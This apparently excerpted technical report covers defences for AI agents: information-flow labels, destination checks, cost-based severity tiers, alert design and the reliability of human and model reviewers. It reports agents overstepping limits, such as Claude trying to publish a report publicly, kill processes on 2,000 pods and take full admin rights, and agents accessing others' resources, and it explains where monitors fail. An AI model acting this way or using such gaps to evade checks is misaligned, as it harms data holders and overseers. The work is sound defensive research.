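Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla may read a design, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read a price list. If an agent combines the two in a report, only Ben and Carla may read the result, because only they could read both sources. The general rules are:

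```
readers(report) = readers(design) ∩ readers(price list)
allow send(report, recipients)
  only if every recipient is in readers(report)
```

The symbol ∩ means the people who appear in both lists. The agent could send the report to Ben but not to Ana, who isn't allowed to see the prices. Posting it on a public website would make everyone a recipient, so the check would block that too. The check works without reading the report, but only if the sources are labeled correctly. A company could take the labels from existing access lists, such as the list of people who can open a repository.

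A language model mixes everything in its context, and nobody can reliably tell which inputs affected which sentence. The safe assumption is that each output inherits the labels of all the inputs. Once an agent has read a few restricted files, almost nobody is allowed to receive anything it writes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the extreme case as a label explosion, in which every piece of data carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything.

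CaMeL and FIDES, both from 2025, are designed to limit this by keeping some data out of the main model's context. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that in CaMeL, one model reads only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A second model, which can't call tools, extracts information from emails, web pages and other outside text. An interpreter runs the plan and stores each extracted value in a variable, with a label recording its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy compares the labels on the arguments with what the tool would do, and allows or denies the call.

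CaMeL's plan can't change in response to what the tools return. FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) present in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, is more flexible. It hides a tool's result in a variable only if the result would add a restriction to the main model's context. The model can then pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or read it and accept the restriction on later calls.

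### Security gained and tasks lost

Most tests of these systems concern prompt injection, so they use a second kind of label, which records whether data came from a source an attacker could have altered. Costa and colleagues ran FIDES on AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test Sapien, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent's model. An unprotected agent carried out 152 real injections. FIDES allowed 21 with its label checks off and none with them on. An ordinary agent with the same checks also allowed none, so the checks provided the security. Hiding data in variables, as FIDES does, let the agent finish more tasks in most areas.

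| Type of task | Completed with no protection | Completed by an ordinary agent with label checks | Completed by FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

These rates are for tasks without an attack. FIDES did much worse than an unprotected agent everywhere, partly because GPT-4o often confused the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Other failures were by design, because many banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the checks are meant to block when the file might come from an attacker.

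*SecureClaw* (2026) tested CaMeL on the same benchmark and found a larger drop in completed tasks. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. The researchers ran CaMeL's published code through an adapter, which may have put it at a disadvantage. But Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, also found that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of AgentDojo's banking tasks it completed.

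A perfect security score may provide little information about the labels. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), CaMeL and the newer system ELBA both resisted all 105 attacks on AgentDojo's Slack tasks even with their policies switched off.

### Successors in 2026

Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia on top of FIDES. Prudentia shows the agent the labels and policies so that it can plan around them, and a person can approve a call that the labels would otherwise block. With OpenAI's o4-mini, Prudentia completed 73.2% of AgentDojo's tasks with about 19 approvals across the whole set, while FIDES completed 75.7% with about 37. The comparison assumes that the person always approves correctly.

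Prudentia lets the user declare a piece of outside data trustworthy, which can replace many separate approvals. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to let the user lift a document's confidentiality with a similar single decision, because whether to release private information often depends heavily on the situation. An owner of intellectual property would probably want the same restriction.

Garby and colleagues address a different weakness, which is that tracking can't protect information it fails to follow. They found gaps in CaMeL where information could move without its labels. Their own system, LLMbda, attaches a label to every value in a small programming language, and they verified its security guarantees with the proof checker Lean. An agent written in LLMbda resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs on the banking tasks, and it completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with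 its checks turned off.

Labels can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to teams of agents by keeping instructions distinct from outside data in the messages they exchange. The researchers observed no successful attacks on this version, though some ordinary tasks still failed.

Cost may limit these designs in practice. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL and FIDES to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The CaMeL version had a token overhead of 1.88 times (tokens are the units of text providers charge for). The FIDES version had an overhead of 29.6 times because it sent the full history back to the main model at every step.

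None of this solves the main problem with coding agents. Hiding data in variables works when the agent only has to pass the data along, but a coding agent has to read proprietary code to fix it. After that, its whole context is confidential, and a strict system would block even a harmless bug report to a public project unless a person approved it.

### Checking the destination

A destination check can be much simpler. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a network policy for the company's own coding agents that allows expected sites, blocks others such as the text-sharing site pastebin.com, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

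A site's name isn't always specific enough, because GitHub hosts both private and public repositories at the same address. When an agent pushes code, auto mode checks which kind of repository it is pushing to. Anthropic has also given the reviewer separate rules for where the agent may share secrets, such as access keys, and other confidential information. Code that belongs in a team's private repository can go there but not to a public one.

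A private repository may not belong to the company, so the check also needs to verify who owns it. The owner can also make the repository public later, when no agent is involved and the check doesn't run.

A destination check also can't detect what the agent sends to an approved site. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) describes a system that restricts coding agents' access to files and networks. In tests of that system, the two attacks that still succeeded sent secrets to permitted destinations. The paper suggests either tracking the data or making sure that no part of the system has both access to sensitive data and a way to send data out. The second option is hard to apply fully to an agent whose model runs elsewhere, because the connection to the model is itself a way to send data out.

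### A report on its way to a public site

An incident inside Anthropic helps compare these methods. Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive, and when the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode denied the call and asked the user what to do next. Anthropic doesn't describe the report's contents or say exactly what the reviewer based its decision on, so the results below are inferences about how each method would have handled the call.

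| Method | What it would have seen | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity label | A label, if the report had one and the upload preserved it | Block if labelled; otherwise a miss |
| Pattern matching | Access keys or other text in a known format | Probably a miss if the report was ordinary prose |
| Exact-data matching | Any values on the company's list | Block only if the report contained one |
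| Fingerprint | Text from a registered template or document | Block only if enough of the text matched |
| Decoy | Nothing, unless the agent had used a decoy | Miss |
| Volume limit | One report, probably small | Miss |
| Information-flow tracking | Data for employees going to a site that anyone can read | Block, if the sources had correct labels |
| Destination check | A public site | Block or hold, depending on the policy |

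The two uploads contained the same report, but only the first was acceptable. A method that checks only content would treat them the same way, either blocking the user's work or allowing the report to be published. Most DLP products avoid this by combining the content match with a rule about the destination, but they still have to recognise the report as sensitive.

The destination check is the most dependable method in this case because it doesn't have to recognise the material. But it would treat a code sample the company wanted to publish the same way as sensitive material, so it needs either a label on the material or the user's request to tell the two apart.

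Information-flow tracking would also depend on how the company wrote its policy. In the tests by Kolluri and colleagues, a tool that sends data out could run if every recipient was allowed to read the data, or if no untrusted text had influenced the decision to send it. The second condition assumes that an agent does what the user wants unless untrusted text influences it. Claude's fallback may have met this second condition, since Anthropic mentions no attacker. The policy would have to check the recipients every time to stop an overeager agent.

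## How severity tiers decide between an alert and a block

Severity tiers determine in advance whether the system blocks a flagged tool call or alerts the owner, so the system only has to decide which tier the call belongs to. Blocking was right for the report that Claude tried to publish on a public site, and it would have been right even if the reviewer had been only half sure that the user didn't want it there. An agent renaming a draft without being asked probably warrants an alert to the owner at most.

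### Harm and likelihood

The right tier depends on how likely the action is to be out of scope and how much harm it would do if it were. The two vary independently. If a user asks an agent to delete a production database, the deletion is unlikely to be out of scope, but it would do serious harm if it were. If an agent reformats a file that nobody mentioned, it has almost certainly gone beyond its task, but the change is easy to undo.

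A single score hides this difference. *Add guardian approval MVP (#13692)*, the code change that introduced Codex's reviewer, had it give each request a risk score and approve only those below 80. A requested deletion and an unrequested reformatting could both have scored 50. Codex now reports two ratings, which Daniel Vaughan's *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* (2026) describes as a risk level, from low to critical, and an assessment of the user's authorisation, from unknown to high. In Vaughan's example, the agent tries to give administrator rights to an account. The reviewer rates the risk high and the authorisation low, and denies the request.

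Four features of an action usually push it into a higher tier:

- It is hard to reverse, like the disclosure of a confidential file.
- It reaches many things at once. In one session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (small groups of programs that run together on a cluster of servers). It had also queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of processors.
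- It involves sensitive data. An upload may be harmless if the file is a press release and ruinous if it is an unreleased design.
- The user's authorisation for it is weak. Someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account.

Auto mode caught both actions at Anthropic. The first three features make an action more harmful, while weak authorisation only makes it more likely that nobody wanted the action.

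Anthropic had a model score each of the flagged Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 on two separate scales from 0 to 10. One scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action, and the other measured harm. On the harm scale, 0 meant a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. A score of 7 meant serious damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to the whole company, such as leaking all its source code.

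The earlier figures of 6.3% for manual approval and 2.4% for auto mode count sessions that scored at least 7 for something the user hadn't explicitly requested. Without the second scale, a deletion the user had ordered would have counted against the agent. Anthropic found the same gap at every severity level it tested, so the result doesn't depend on the threshold of 7.

Severity scores like these show which outcomes are worse, but not by how much. A 10 may be thousands of times worse than a 7, so multiplying the score by a probability would badly understate the worst cases. Comparing an alert with a block requires estimating the actual losses from each.

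### The cost of each response

Suppose a check estimates that a proposed action has a probability p of being out of scope. Four other quantities matter:

- H is the harm if an out-of-scope action runs.
- r is the share of that harm that the owner can still avert after an alert.
- A is the cost of an alert, mostly the owner's time.
- B is the cost of a false block, mostly lost work.

The expected cost of each response is:

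```
allow:  pH
alert:  p(1 − r)H + A
block:  (1 − p)B
```

Allowing costs something only if the action is out of scope, and blocking only if it is legitimate. An alert always costs A, and it leaves the part of the harm that the owner can't avert. Setting these costs equal in pairs gives the thresholds:

```
alert is cheaper than allow when  p > A / (rH)
block is cheaper than alert when  p > (B − A) / ((1 − r)H + B)
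block is cheaper than allow when  p > B / (H + B)
```

Suppose an agent tries to change the tags on a batch of customer records. A mistake would cost $50 to clean up, and the owner could avoid 90% of that cost by responding to an alert. An alert costs $5 and a false block costs $20. These figures are invented to show how the response changes with p.

| Chance the action is out of scope | Cost of allowing | Cost of alerting | Cost of blocking | Cheapest |
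|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2.50 | $5.25 | $19.00 | Allow |
| 30% | $15.00 | $6.50 | $14.00 | Alert |
| 80% | $40.00 | $9.00 | $4.00 | Block |

The thresholds are about 11% and 60%. Below 11%, the system should allow the action, because the owner's time is worth more than the harm an alert would avert. Between 11% and 60%, an alert minimizes the total loss because most of the damage can still be undone. If the owner could avert less than 35% of the harm, an alert would never be the best response, and the system should switch directly from allowing to blocking at about 29%.

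Now suppose the agent tries to send a confidential design to an outside server, which would cause $200,000 in harm. An alert can't avert any of that harm, because the file is already gone by the time the owner sees the alert. With r at zero, an alert costs $5 more than allowing the action, so it is never a worthwhile substitute for a block. Blocking is cheaper than allowing once p exceeds 20/200,020, or about 1 in 10,000.

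The size of the harm matters a great deal even when an alert works well. Even if the owner could avert 90% of the $200,000 loss, blocking would still be the cheapest option once the chance that the action was out of scope exceeded about 1 in 1,300. A scheme that uses alerts for the most harmful actions therefore needs either an owner who can avert nearly all the harm or very strong evidence that the actions are in scope.

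### Holding the call for a person

Holding is a fourth option. Let h be the share of out-of-scope actions that the person would refuse, and D the cost of the interruption and the delay. If the person never refuses a legitimate call, the expected cost is:

```
hold:  p(1 − h)H + D
```

This has the same form as the cost of an alert. When an action is irreversible, r falls to zero, but h doesn't, because a held action hasn't happened yet. Holding is therefore most useful where an alert would come too late.

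Its value depends heavily on h. In the $200,000 example, suppose a hold costs $10 and the reviewer refuses 90% of out-of-scope actions. Holding is then cheapest when p is between about 1 in 18,000 and 1 in 2,000, and blocking is better above that range.

Anthropic measured a much lower h. It paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. With h at 13.6%, holding is never the best option in the example, because once p is high enough to justify a hold, a block is better still.

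The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, so an engineer responsible for a live database would probably do better. The kind of question also seems to matter. Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Some of that difference must come from users disagreeing with a plan rather than finding it dangerous, but it suggests that people give more thought to a few large decisions than to many small ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which is reasonable if such reviews are rare enough to get proper attention.

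For agents that work within an agreed scope, OpenAI recommends holding only ambiguous or high-risk actions for review. It recommends denying access to hosts outside the scope, data exfiltration and destructive changes outright, and denying a held call if the review times out.

### When out-of-scope actions are rare

The thresholds need a value for p, and a flag from an accurate reviewer doesn't necessarily mean that p is high. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which ten are truly bad. Using auto mode's March error rates, 0.4% false blocks and 17% misses, the expected results are:

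| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of scope | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Legitimate | 40 | 9,950 | 9,990 |

Only about 17% of the flagged actions are out of scope. A flag is strong evidence, since it raises the odds that an action is out of scope roughly 200-fold, but those odds start at about 1 in 1,000. The result depends on the assumption that ten actions in 10,000 are bad. If only one were bad, about 2% of flags would be correct, and if 100 were, about 68% would be. The two error rates also come from different tests, so nobody has measured this combination directly.

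Under the cost model, 17% falls between the thresholds of 11% and 60% for the $50 change to customer records, so the system should let the change run and alert the owner. At the same 17%, the $200,000 transfer should be blocked, so a scheme that gives every flagged call the same response will be wrong for one of them.

About 1 in 6,000 passed actions is out of scope, which exceeds the 1 in 10,000 at which blocking the $200,000 transfer becomes worthwhile. If this average applied to such transfers, the system should block them even when the reviewer finds nothing wrong. This doesn't justify blocking every powerful command, because an explicit request from the user can make an action far less likely than average to be out of scope. But it explains why some schemes refuse a few kinds of action whatever the reviewer concludes about the user's intent.

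### Keeping costs out of the estimate

The seriousness of a mistake should change only the threshold, not the estimate of p. It would be simpler to tell the reviewer model how serious a mistake would be and let it choose the response, but that information might also change its estimate of p. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewer models keep the estimate separate from the threshold.

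Researchers asked four models to estimate the chance that a code patch would fail its tests, and to accept or reject it. The 720 patches came in pairs, one that had passed and one that had failed. One version of the prompt weighted both errors equally. The other weighted accepting a bad patch ten times as heavily as rejecting a good one, which lowers the threshold for rejection from a 50% chance of failure to 1/11, or about 9%. The threshold between allowing and blocking an action uses the same formula. The patches and evidence were the same in both versions, so the estimates should have been too.

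The models' estimates of failure moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average. Much of this was noise, because the models also gave different answers when given the same prompt twice. The movement beyond that noise was only two to seven points, and it was clear for three of the four models. It wasn't always toward caution, since three models gave lower average estimates of failure when failure had worse consequences. In one of the tests, Mistral's model gave the threshold printed in the prompt as its estimate in 37 of 80 cases, compared with none when the prompt didn't contain that number.

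The models' decisions were poor as well. On a scale where rejecting every patch gives a loss of 1, their decisions under the 10:1 prompt gave losses between 1.37 and 3.74. When Kudum and colleagues took the estimates from the equal-cost prompt and applied the 10:1 threshold in code, the loss fell to between 1.00 and 1.13. This removed most of the loss above 1, but mainly by rejecting at least 97.75% of the patches. Applying the threshold in code makes the decisions more consistent, but it doesn't make a weak estimate good enough to act on.

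The problem doesn't seem specific to code, although a failed test isn't an out-of-scope action and fewer than half of real tool calls are bad. A system can avoid it by having the model estimate how likely the action is to be out of scope, looking up the harm in a table, and comparing the two with a few lines of code.

### A gate with an explicit threshold

JevAct, a gate for customer-service agents described in *Think Before You Act* (2026), is one of the few published systems that act on a stated probability. Before deployment, a language model turns the company's policy into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the customer has confirmed the details of a booking. When the agent proposes a change to a record, ordinary code checks facts such as dates and amounts. A second model, Kev, then gives a probability for each answer without writing any text.

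JevAct treats a requirement as unmet only if Kev gives it a 5% chance or less of being met. Under the formula for weighing false blocks against missed harm, blocking only at 95% certainty would make sense if a false block were 19 times as bad as the harm a correct block prevents. The high bar may also be justified because each call is checked with about a dozen questions. If each question had an independent 5% chance of raising a false flag, nearly half of legitimate calls would get at least one.

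When JevAct flags a call, it returns the call to the agent with an explanation. The agent can then revise it, at most twice for a change to a record. After that, its next proposal runs without a check, so the gate can't stop the agent indefinitely. This suits actions that do little harm, but it would be a poor design for the $200,000 transfer.

The researchers compared agents with and without the gate on three sets of simulated tasks. They ran each task three times.

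| Tasks | Agents tested | Change in tasks solved in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom support | 8 | All improved, by 16.9 points on average |
| Airline bookings | 6 | Four improved, two got worse |
| General tool use, with no written policy | 9 | All improved, by 0.1 to 9.6 points |

These figures measure completed tasks, not harm prevented. The telecom tasks, where agents failed mainly by giving up too early, used a further check for this, with a threshold of 50%. The telecom improvement disappeared when the researchers used a different model to play the customer.

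A single run with GPT-4.1 on the airline tasks suggests roughly what each part contributed. The agent solved 50% of the tasks without the gate and 72% with it. It solved 68% with only the ordinary code checks and 57.1% with only Kev's questions. Returning every proposed change once, whether or not anything was wrong with it, left the result at 50%. But with another agent, flagging at random helped as much as the full gate, so that agent's improvement may have come from a second attempt rather than from the judgments.

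The probabilities also measure only whether an action breaks the rules in the questions, which is narrower than whether it is in scope. Of 260 labelled calls, 101 were incorrect, and 42 of those broke none of the rules. No threshold could have caught those 42, because the questions covered the company's policy rather than what the customer had asked for.

The researchers also dropped any question for which Kev confidently found a violation in more than 10% of a tool's calls during development, without checking whether those calls were really wrong. If the agent had broken a rule that often, this filter would have removed the question most needed to catch it. On the airline tasks, they also disabled the check for giving up too early, because it had flagged 26% of the hand-offs in conversations that ended successfully. They had better evidence for that decision because they knew the outcomes.

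### Tiers in commercial products

Commercial products mostly use a few named levels instead of probabilities. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* gives the rules for Codex's reviewer:

| Risk level | What happens to the request |
|---|---|
| Low or medium | It can proceed if the policy allows it |
| High | It can proceed only if the user's authorisation is sufficient and no deny rule matches |
| Critical | The reviewer denies it |

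The user's authorisation is an explicit condition only for high-risk requests, which roughly fits the cost model. At the lower levels, the harm is too small to justify a block on weak evidence. At the critical level, an action should run only if it is almost certainly in scope, and no reviewer model is accurate enough to establish that. The scheme has no separate alert tier, though the Codex app lists each review with its outcome and can show both ratings. If the reviewer fails or times out, the request doesn't run.

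According to OpenAI's guide to Auto-review, a user can approve a recently denied action for one retry. The approval covers only that exact action, and the reviewer still examines the retry. The reviewer can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

Anthropic calls its equivalent of the critical level a hard deny. In auto mode, this covers data exfiltration, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. The reviewer is supposed to block such an action even if the user asks for it. Organisations can add other actions to the hard deny category. A user who wants the transfer has to run the command personally or leave auto mode.

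A hard deny removes only one source of error. The reviewer can no longer mistake a vague remark for permission, which caused most of the misses Anthropic examined in March, but it can still misjudge whether an action is exfiltration. False blocks may also lead a user to leave auto mode for one legitimate transfer and forget to switch back, in which case the reviewer no longer checks anything else the agent does.

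Microsoft's data protection software, Purview, has more steps between allowing and blocking. For human employees, Microsoft lists a warning, a block that the employee can override by giving a reason, and a block with no override. Purview can also move a stored file to quarantine. By default, it logs all monitored activity, whatever the response. The override is a simple way to reduce the harm from a false block, because the person who knows why the file has to go out can send it at once, and somebody can check the recorded reason later.

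Microsoft lists only two options, auditing and blocking, for Agent 365, its system for managing agents. Both apply only to exchanges between agents and people through Teams, email and shared files. The agent isn't aware of a block, so Microsoft tells the agent's owner to monitor the policy and understand how blocks affect later steps. Without that monitoring, a false block could disrupt those steps as well as stop the message.

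The software company MuleSoft puts the alert and the block in separate policies in *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*. The first policy examines traffic between an agent and its model and flags signs of personal data leaks, prompt injection or attempts to gain extra privileges. A person must review the flags before any agent is quarantined, and can clear them instead. The second policy cuts a quarantined agent off from its model.

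Quarantine stops all of an agent's work, so a mistaken quarantine does far more harm than a single false block. That is a reason to have a person decide, and MuleSoft makes the decision easy to reverse. But a flagged agent keeps running until somebody reviews it. MuleSoft's detection policy therefore puts every kind of anomaly in the alert tier, including those where the cost model's r is close to zero.

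Sometimes an alert is the only option because the check runs after the action. Speakeasy, which sells security software for agents, explains that its detectors for destructive tools and destructive commands examine activity that has already happened, so they can flag an action but never block it. An administrator could put deletions in the highest tier and still get only an alert.

### Who sets the tiers

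The people who can best estimate an action's harm often differ from those who lose work when it is wrongly blocked. If a sales team's agent tries to export the finance department's records, the finance department knows how much harm a leak would do, while the sales team loses work if a legitimate export is blocked. If either set the tier alone, the sales team would tend to put it too low and the finance department too high. Codex handles this by letting individual users write their own policy for the reviewer but giving an organisation's managed policy precedence.

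A tool developer's labels also affect whether a call needs approval. Codex always requires approval for calls to outside tools labeled destructive, even if they are also labeled read-only. This is the safer choice when the labels conflict, but it doesn't help if the developer leaves out the "destructive" label.

*Declare the risk, in a table*, Rivera's tutorial on building an agent for a bank, recommends setting the tier by what the action does if it succeeds, not by who requests it. Sending a replacement card to the address on file is medium risk, but sending it to an address that the caller has just given, or to one of unknown origin, is high risk. The table lists actions rather than callers so that a dangerous new tool can't silently inherit a weak check. Under Agentao's default, by contrast, such a tool could run unchecked.

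Users often put everything in the lowest tier. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and that 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of internal users let Codex run any command beginning with `python` outside the sandbox, which they attribute to frustration with constant approval requests. Putting too many harmless actions in the "hold" tier can therefore leave the dangerous ones unchecked.

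Other mistakes come from misunderstanding what a setting does. Codex lets users turn five categories of approval request on or off. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* warns that people often set a category to "false" expecting Codex to approve those requests automatically, when it actually rejects them all. This mistake is at least noticeable, because work stops.

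A missed alert or block is harder to notice than an unnecessary one. MuleSoft's detection policy forwards every request and detects nothing until someone adds a rule, and a custom rule has no effect unless it describes what to look for. The detection and quarantine policies must also identify agents in the same way, or quarantine may fail to stop the flagged agent. By default, MuleSoft suppresses repeat alerts about the same agent and the same kind of anomaly for an hour. This saves the owner's time, but an agent that leaks hundreds of records in that hour may produce only one alert, the same as an agent that leaks one record.

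Tiers that depend on sensitivity labels can overlook sensitive content that has no label. Microsoft notes that new content created by Agent 365 doesn't inherit the labels of its sources, so a rule that blocks documents labelled "confidential" would miss an agent's summary of one.

Administrators can reduce these errors by trying a policy before enforcing it. Microsoft's worked examples for Purview start by only recording matches, then add alerts, and then block actions but allow an override. The first stage shows how many legitimate actions the rule would have blocked. This works well for common actions that do little harm. For an action that is out of scope once in 10,000 times, the trial may end before a single true case occurs, and if one does occur, the policy won't block it.

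## Alerting the owner, and how quickly anyone responds

An alert limits damage only if it reaches somebody who understands it and can act in time. The cost model for severity tiers represents this as r, the share of the harm that an owner can still avert. r depends on who gets the alert, what information it contains and how long that person takes to act.

### Four kinds of owner

An agent's action can concern four owners. A developer working alone may be all four, but in a company they are usually different people.

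| Owner | Knows best | Can usually | Main worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| User who set the task | What they asked for | Stop or resume the session | Lost work |
| Team that runs the agent | How the agent is set up | Stop every copy of the agent | Lost work across many tasks |
| Holder of the data or system | How much harm the action would do | Withdraw access, restore a backup | Damage or disclosure |
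| Security team | Whether other agents are doing the same thing | Isolate machines, cancel credentials | Damage that spreads |

Users know best what they meant, but they are not neutral judges of it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for an internal model that works alone for long periods. The monitor follows the whole session, pausing it and alerting the user if the agent seems to be exceeding a limit. The user can then let the agent continue if the alarm was false.

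OpenAI tested this monitor by recreating situations where the model had previously misbehaved. The monitor missed some actions, all of which OpenAI judged to be low in severity. In one of them, the agent tried without good reason to access other employees' computing resources, and failed. If the monitor had caught this, it would have alerted the user whose task the agent was doing, even though the other employees had more at stake and the user had a reason to let the agent continue.

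A security team has the opposite problem, because it may notice strange activity without knowing what the agent was asked to do. In July 2026, agents that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and the team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. That team knew what the agents were supposed to do, so it could quickly recognise that they had gone out of scope.

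Alerts about a user's own files can go to the user alone. If an action touches somebody else's data, the holder of that data should also get the alert and should decide whether the agent may continue.

### Agents with no recorded owner

Some agents have no recorded owner, so there is no one to alert about them. An employee might set up an agent to run every night and then leave the company, or a team might share one credential among several agents so that nobody can tell whose agent made a call.

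When the company can't identify the agent's owner, it can often still identify and alert the holder of the data or system. It can also alert the security team, which can at least cancel the credential. Neither knows what the agent was supposed to do, so they will take longer to decide and may stop legitimate work.

An alert that nobody reads averts no harm, so r is zero, and the system should block more readily. In the earlier example of an agent changing the tags on customer records, blocking became the best response at a 60% chance that the change was out of scope. Without a useful alert, that threshold falls to about 29%. Refusing to issue a credential to any agent without a named owner is a simpler way to prevent the problem. A team with a duty rota is a better owner than one person, who may be asleep when an alert arrives.

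### What a useful alert contains

Suppose the coding agent from the earlier example tries to push its fix to a public repository, and the harness blocks the push. A useful alert might look like this:

```
STATUS    Blocked before it ran. The agent is still working.
AGENT     Billing assistant, started by Ana at 14:02
REQUEST   "Fix the rounding bug in the billing code"
ACTION    git push demo agent/fix-rounding
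EFFECT    Would copy the fix to acme/public-demo, which is public
RULE      Pushes may go only to acme/billing
SO FAR    Edited two files and ran the tests. No other pushes.
OPTIONS   Stop the agent, or let it continue without this push
```

The status comes first because it determines how urgent the alert is. If the push had already started, the owner would need to interrupt it before reading further. The request appears beside the action so the owner can compare them without searching through a transcript. The effect gives the repository's real name instead of the nickname `demo`.

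The "so far" line matters because a blocked call may be the agent's tenth attempt to do something it shouldn't, and an earlier one may have succeeded. If the system suppresses repeat alerts, as MuleSoft's does by default, updating a running count on the original alert would still show how much the agent had leaked.

The alert shouldn't contain the material it is meant to protect. If an agent tries to send out an access key, an alert that quotes the key copies it into an inbox or chat channel. If the alert includes the agent's explanation of what it was doing, the explanation should be labeled as the agent's own, because it may be wrong.

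### OpenAI's alert to API customers

OpenAI's asynchronous monitor, which checks traffic from other companies' software, sends much less than this. OpenAI's documentation describes an alert that the customer has to assemble in several steps:

1. When the monitor raises an alert, OpenAI sends a webhook, an automatic message from one server to another. It contains the type of event, the time and an identifier for the alert, but nothing about what the agent did.
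2. The customer's server checks the message's digital signature, to make sure that it came from OpenAI, and acknowledges it.
3. The customer's software uses the identifier to request the details. It needs a key for the same project with permission to read safety alerts.
4. OpenAI returns the kind of concern, a reason, the identifiers of the request and response involved, and a field called `request_paused`.
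5. The customer looks up those identifiers in its own records to find the agent, the user and the tool calls.

OpenAI doesn't explain why it splits the alert this way. The split lets the webhook pass through ordinary messaging systems without revealing anything sensitive, but each step can fail. A customer has to set up a webhook for every project it wants alerts from. If its software sends the event's identifier instead of the alert's, or uses another project's key, OpenAI returns a "not found" error. Missing or incomplete records can produce the same error, so the customer may not know whether it made a mistake.

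The reason can also be empty, for example when the customer has an agreement that OpenAI won't retain its data. When OpenAI does give a reason, it is only a category, so the customer needs its own log of tool calls to find out what happened. OpenAI also warns that its alerts aren't a complete audit history.

A `request_paused` value of "true" confirms only that OpenAI registered a block, not that the agent stopped. If the agent has already started three file transfers, OpenAI can refuse its next request to the model, but the transfers are running on the customer's computers and will continue until the customer's software stops them. An owner who reads "paused" and waits until morning to check may find that all three files have been transferred. OpenAI tells customers to check the task's state and its tool records.

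OpenAI also says that an alert means only that somebody should review the agent's actions, not that the agent disobeyed. The webhook goes to a server, and the customer must decide whom to notify. Depending on how the customer's software connects, OpenAI can't stop some requests automatically. For those requests, the response takes as long as the notified person takes to act.

### How well people judge what they see

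The person who gets an alert or a held call still has to make the right decision. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, and an attentive user would approve nearly all of them too, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. A test of whether people notice dangerous commands would have to include some.

In a study of 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic showed each tester one dangerous command among the ordinary prompts. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode's reviewer model.

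| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic published the totals and the two kinds of disagreement, and the other numbers here come from subtraction. Adding a person to auto mode would have raised the share of commands caught only from 89% to 89.6%. Of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, the testers refused six, or about 5%. A person who saw only a few prompts might pay more attention to each, but the study didn't test that.

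The testers' refusal rate fell sharply after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Habit is the obvious explanation, but the later group may also have included more testers who click through prompts quickly, since they reach their 50th prompt sooner.

Besides the testers having little to lose, there are other reasons to treat the results with caution. Anthropic commissioned the study and used it to argue for making auto mode the default. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the study provides little evidence about subtler cases, such as a deletion that goes slightly further than the user intended. Anthropic also doesn't report how many legitimate commands each side refused, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Still, the gap is so large that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it.

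Users reject Claude's plans far more often than its permission prompts, but that doesn't show they would notice a danger in a plan. A study could test this by planting a dangerous step in a plan and counting how many people object.

Specialists make mistakes with alerts too. Anthropic uses automated monitors to find flaws in its training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise. In some cases, human reviewers dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for longer. By spring 2026, problems were appearing faster than the reviewers could deal with them. Anthropic has since begun tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. These flags concerned training tasks rather than agents' actions, but the reviewers had to decide whether each flag was correct, as does anyone who receives an alert about an agent.

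### Monitoring inside OpenAI

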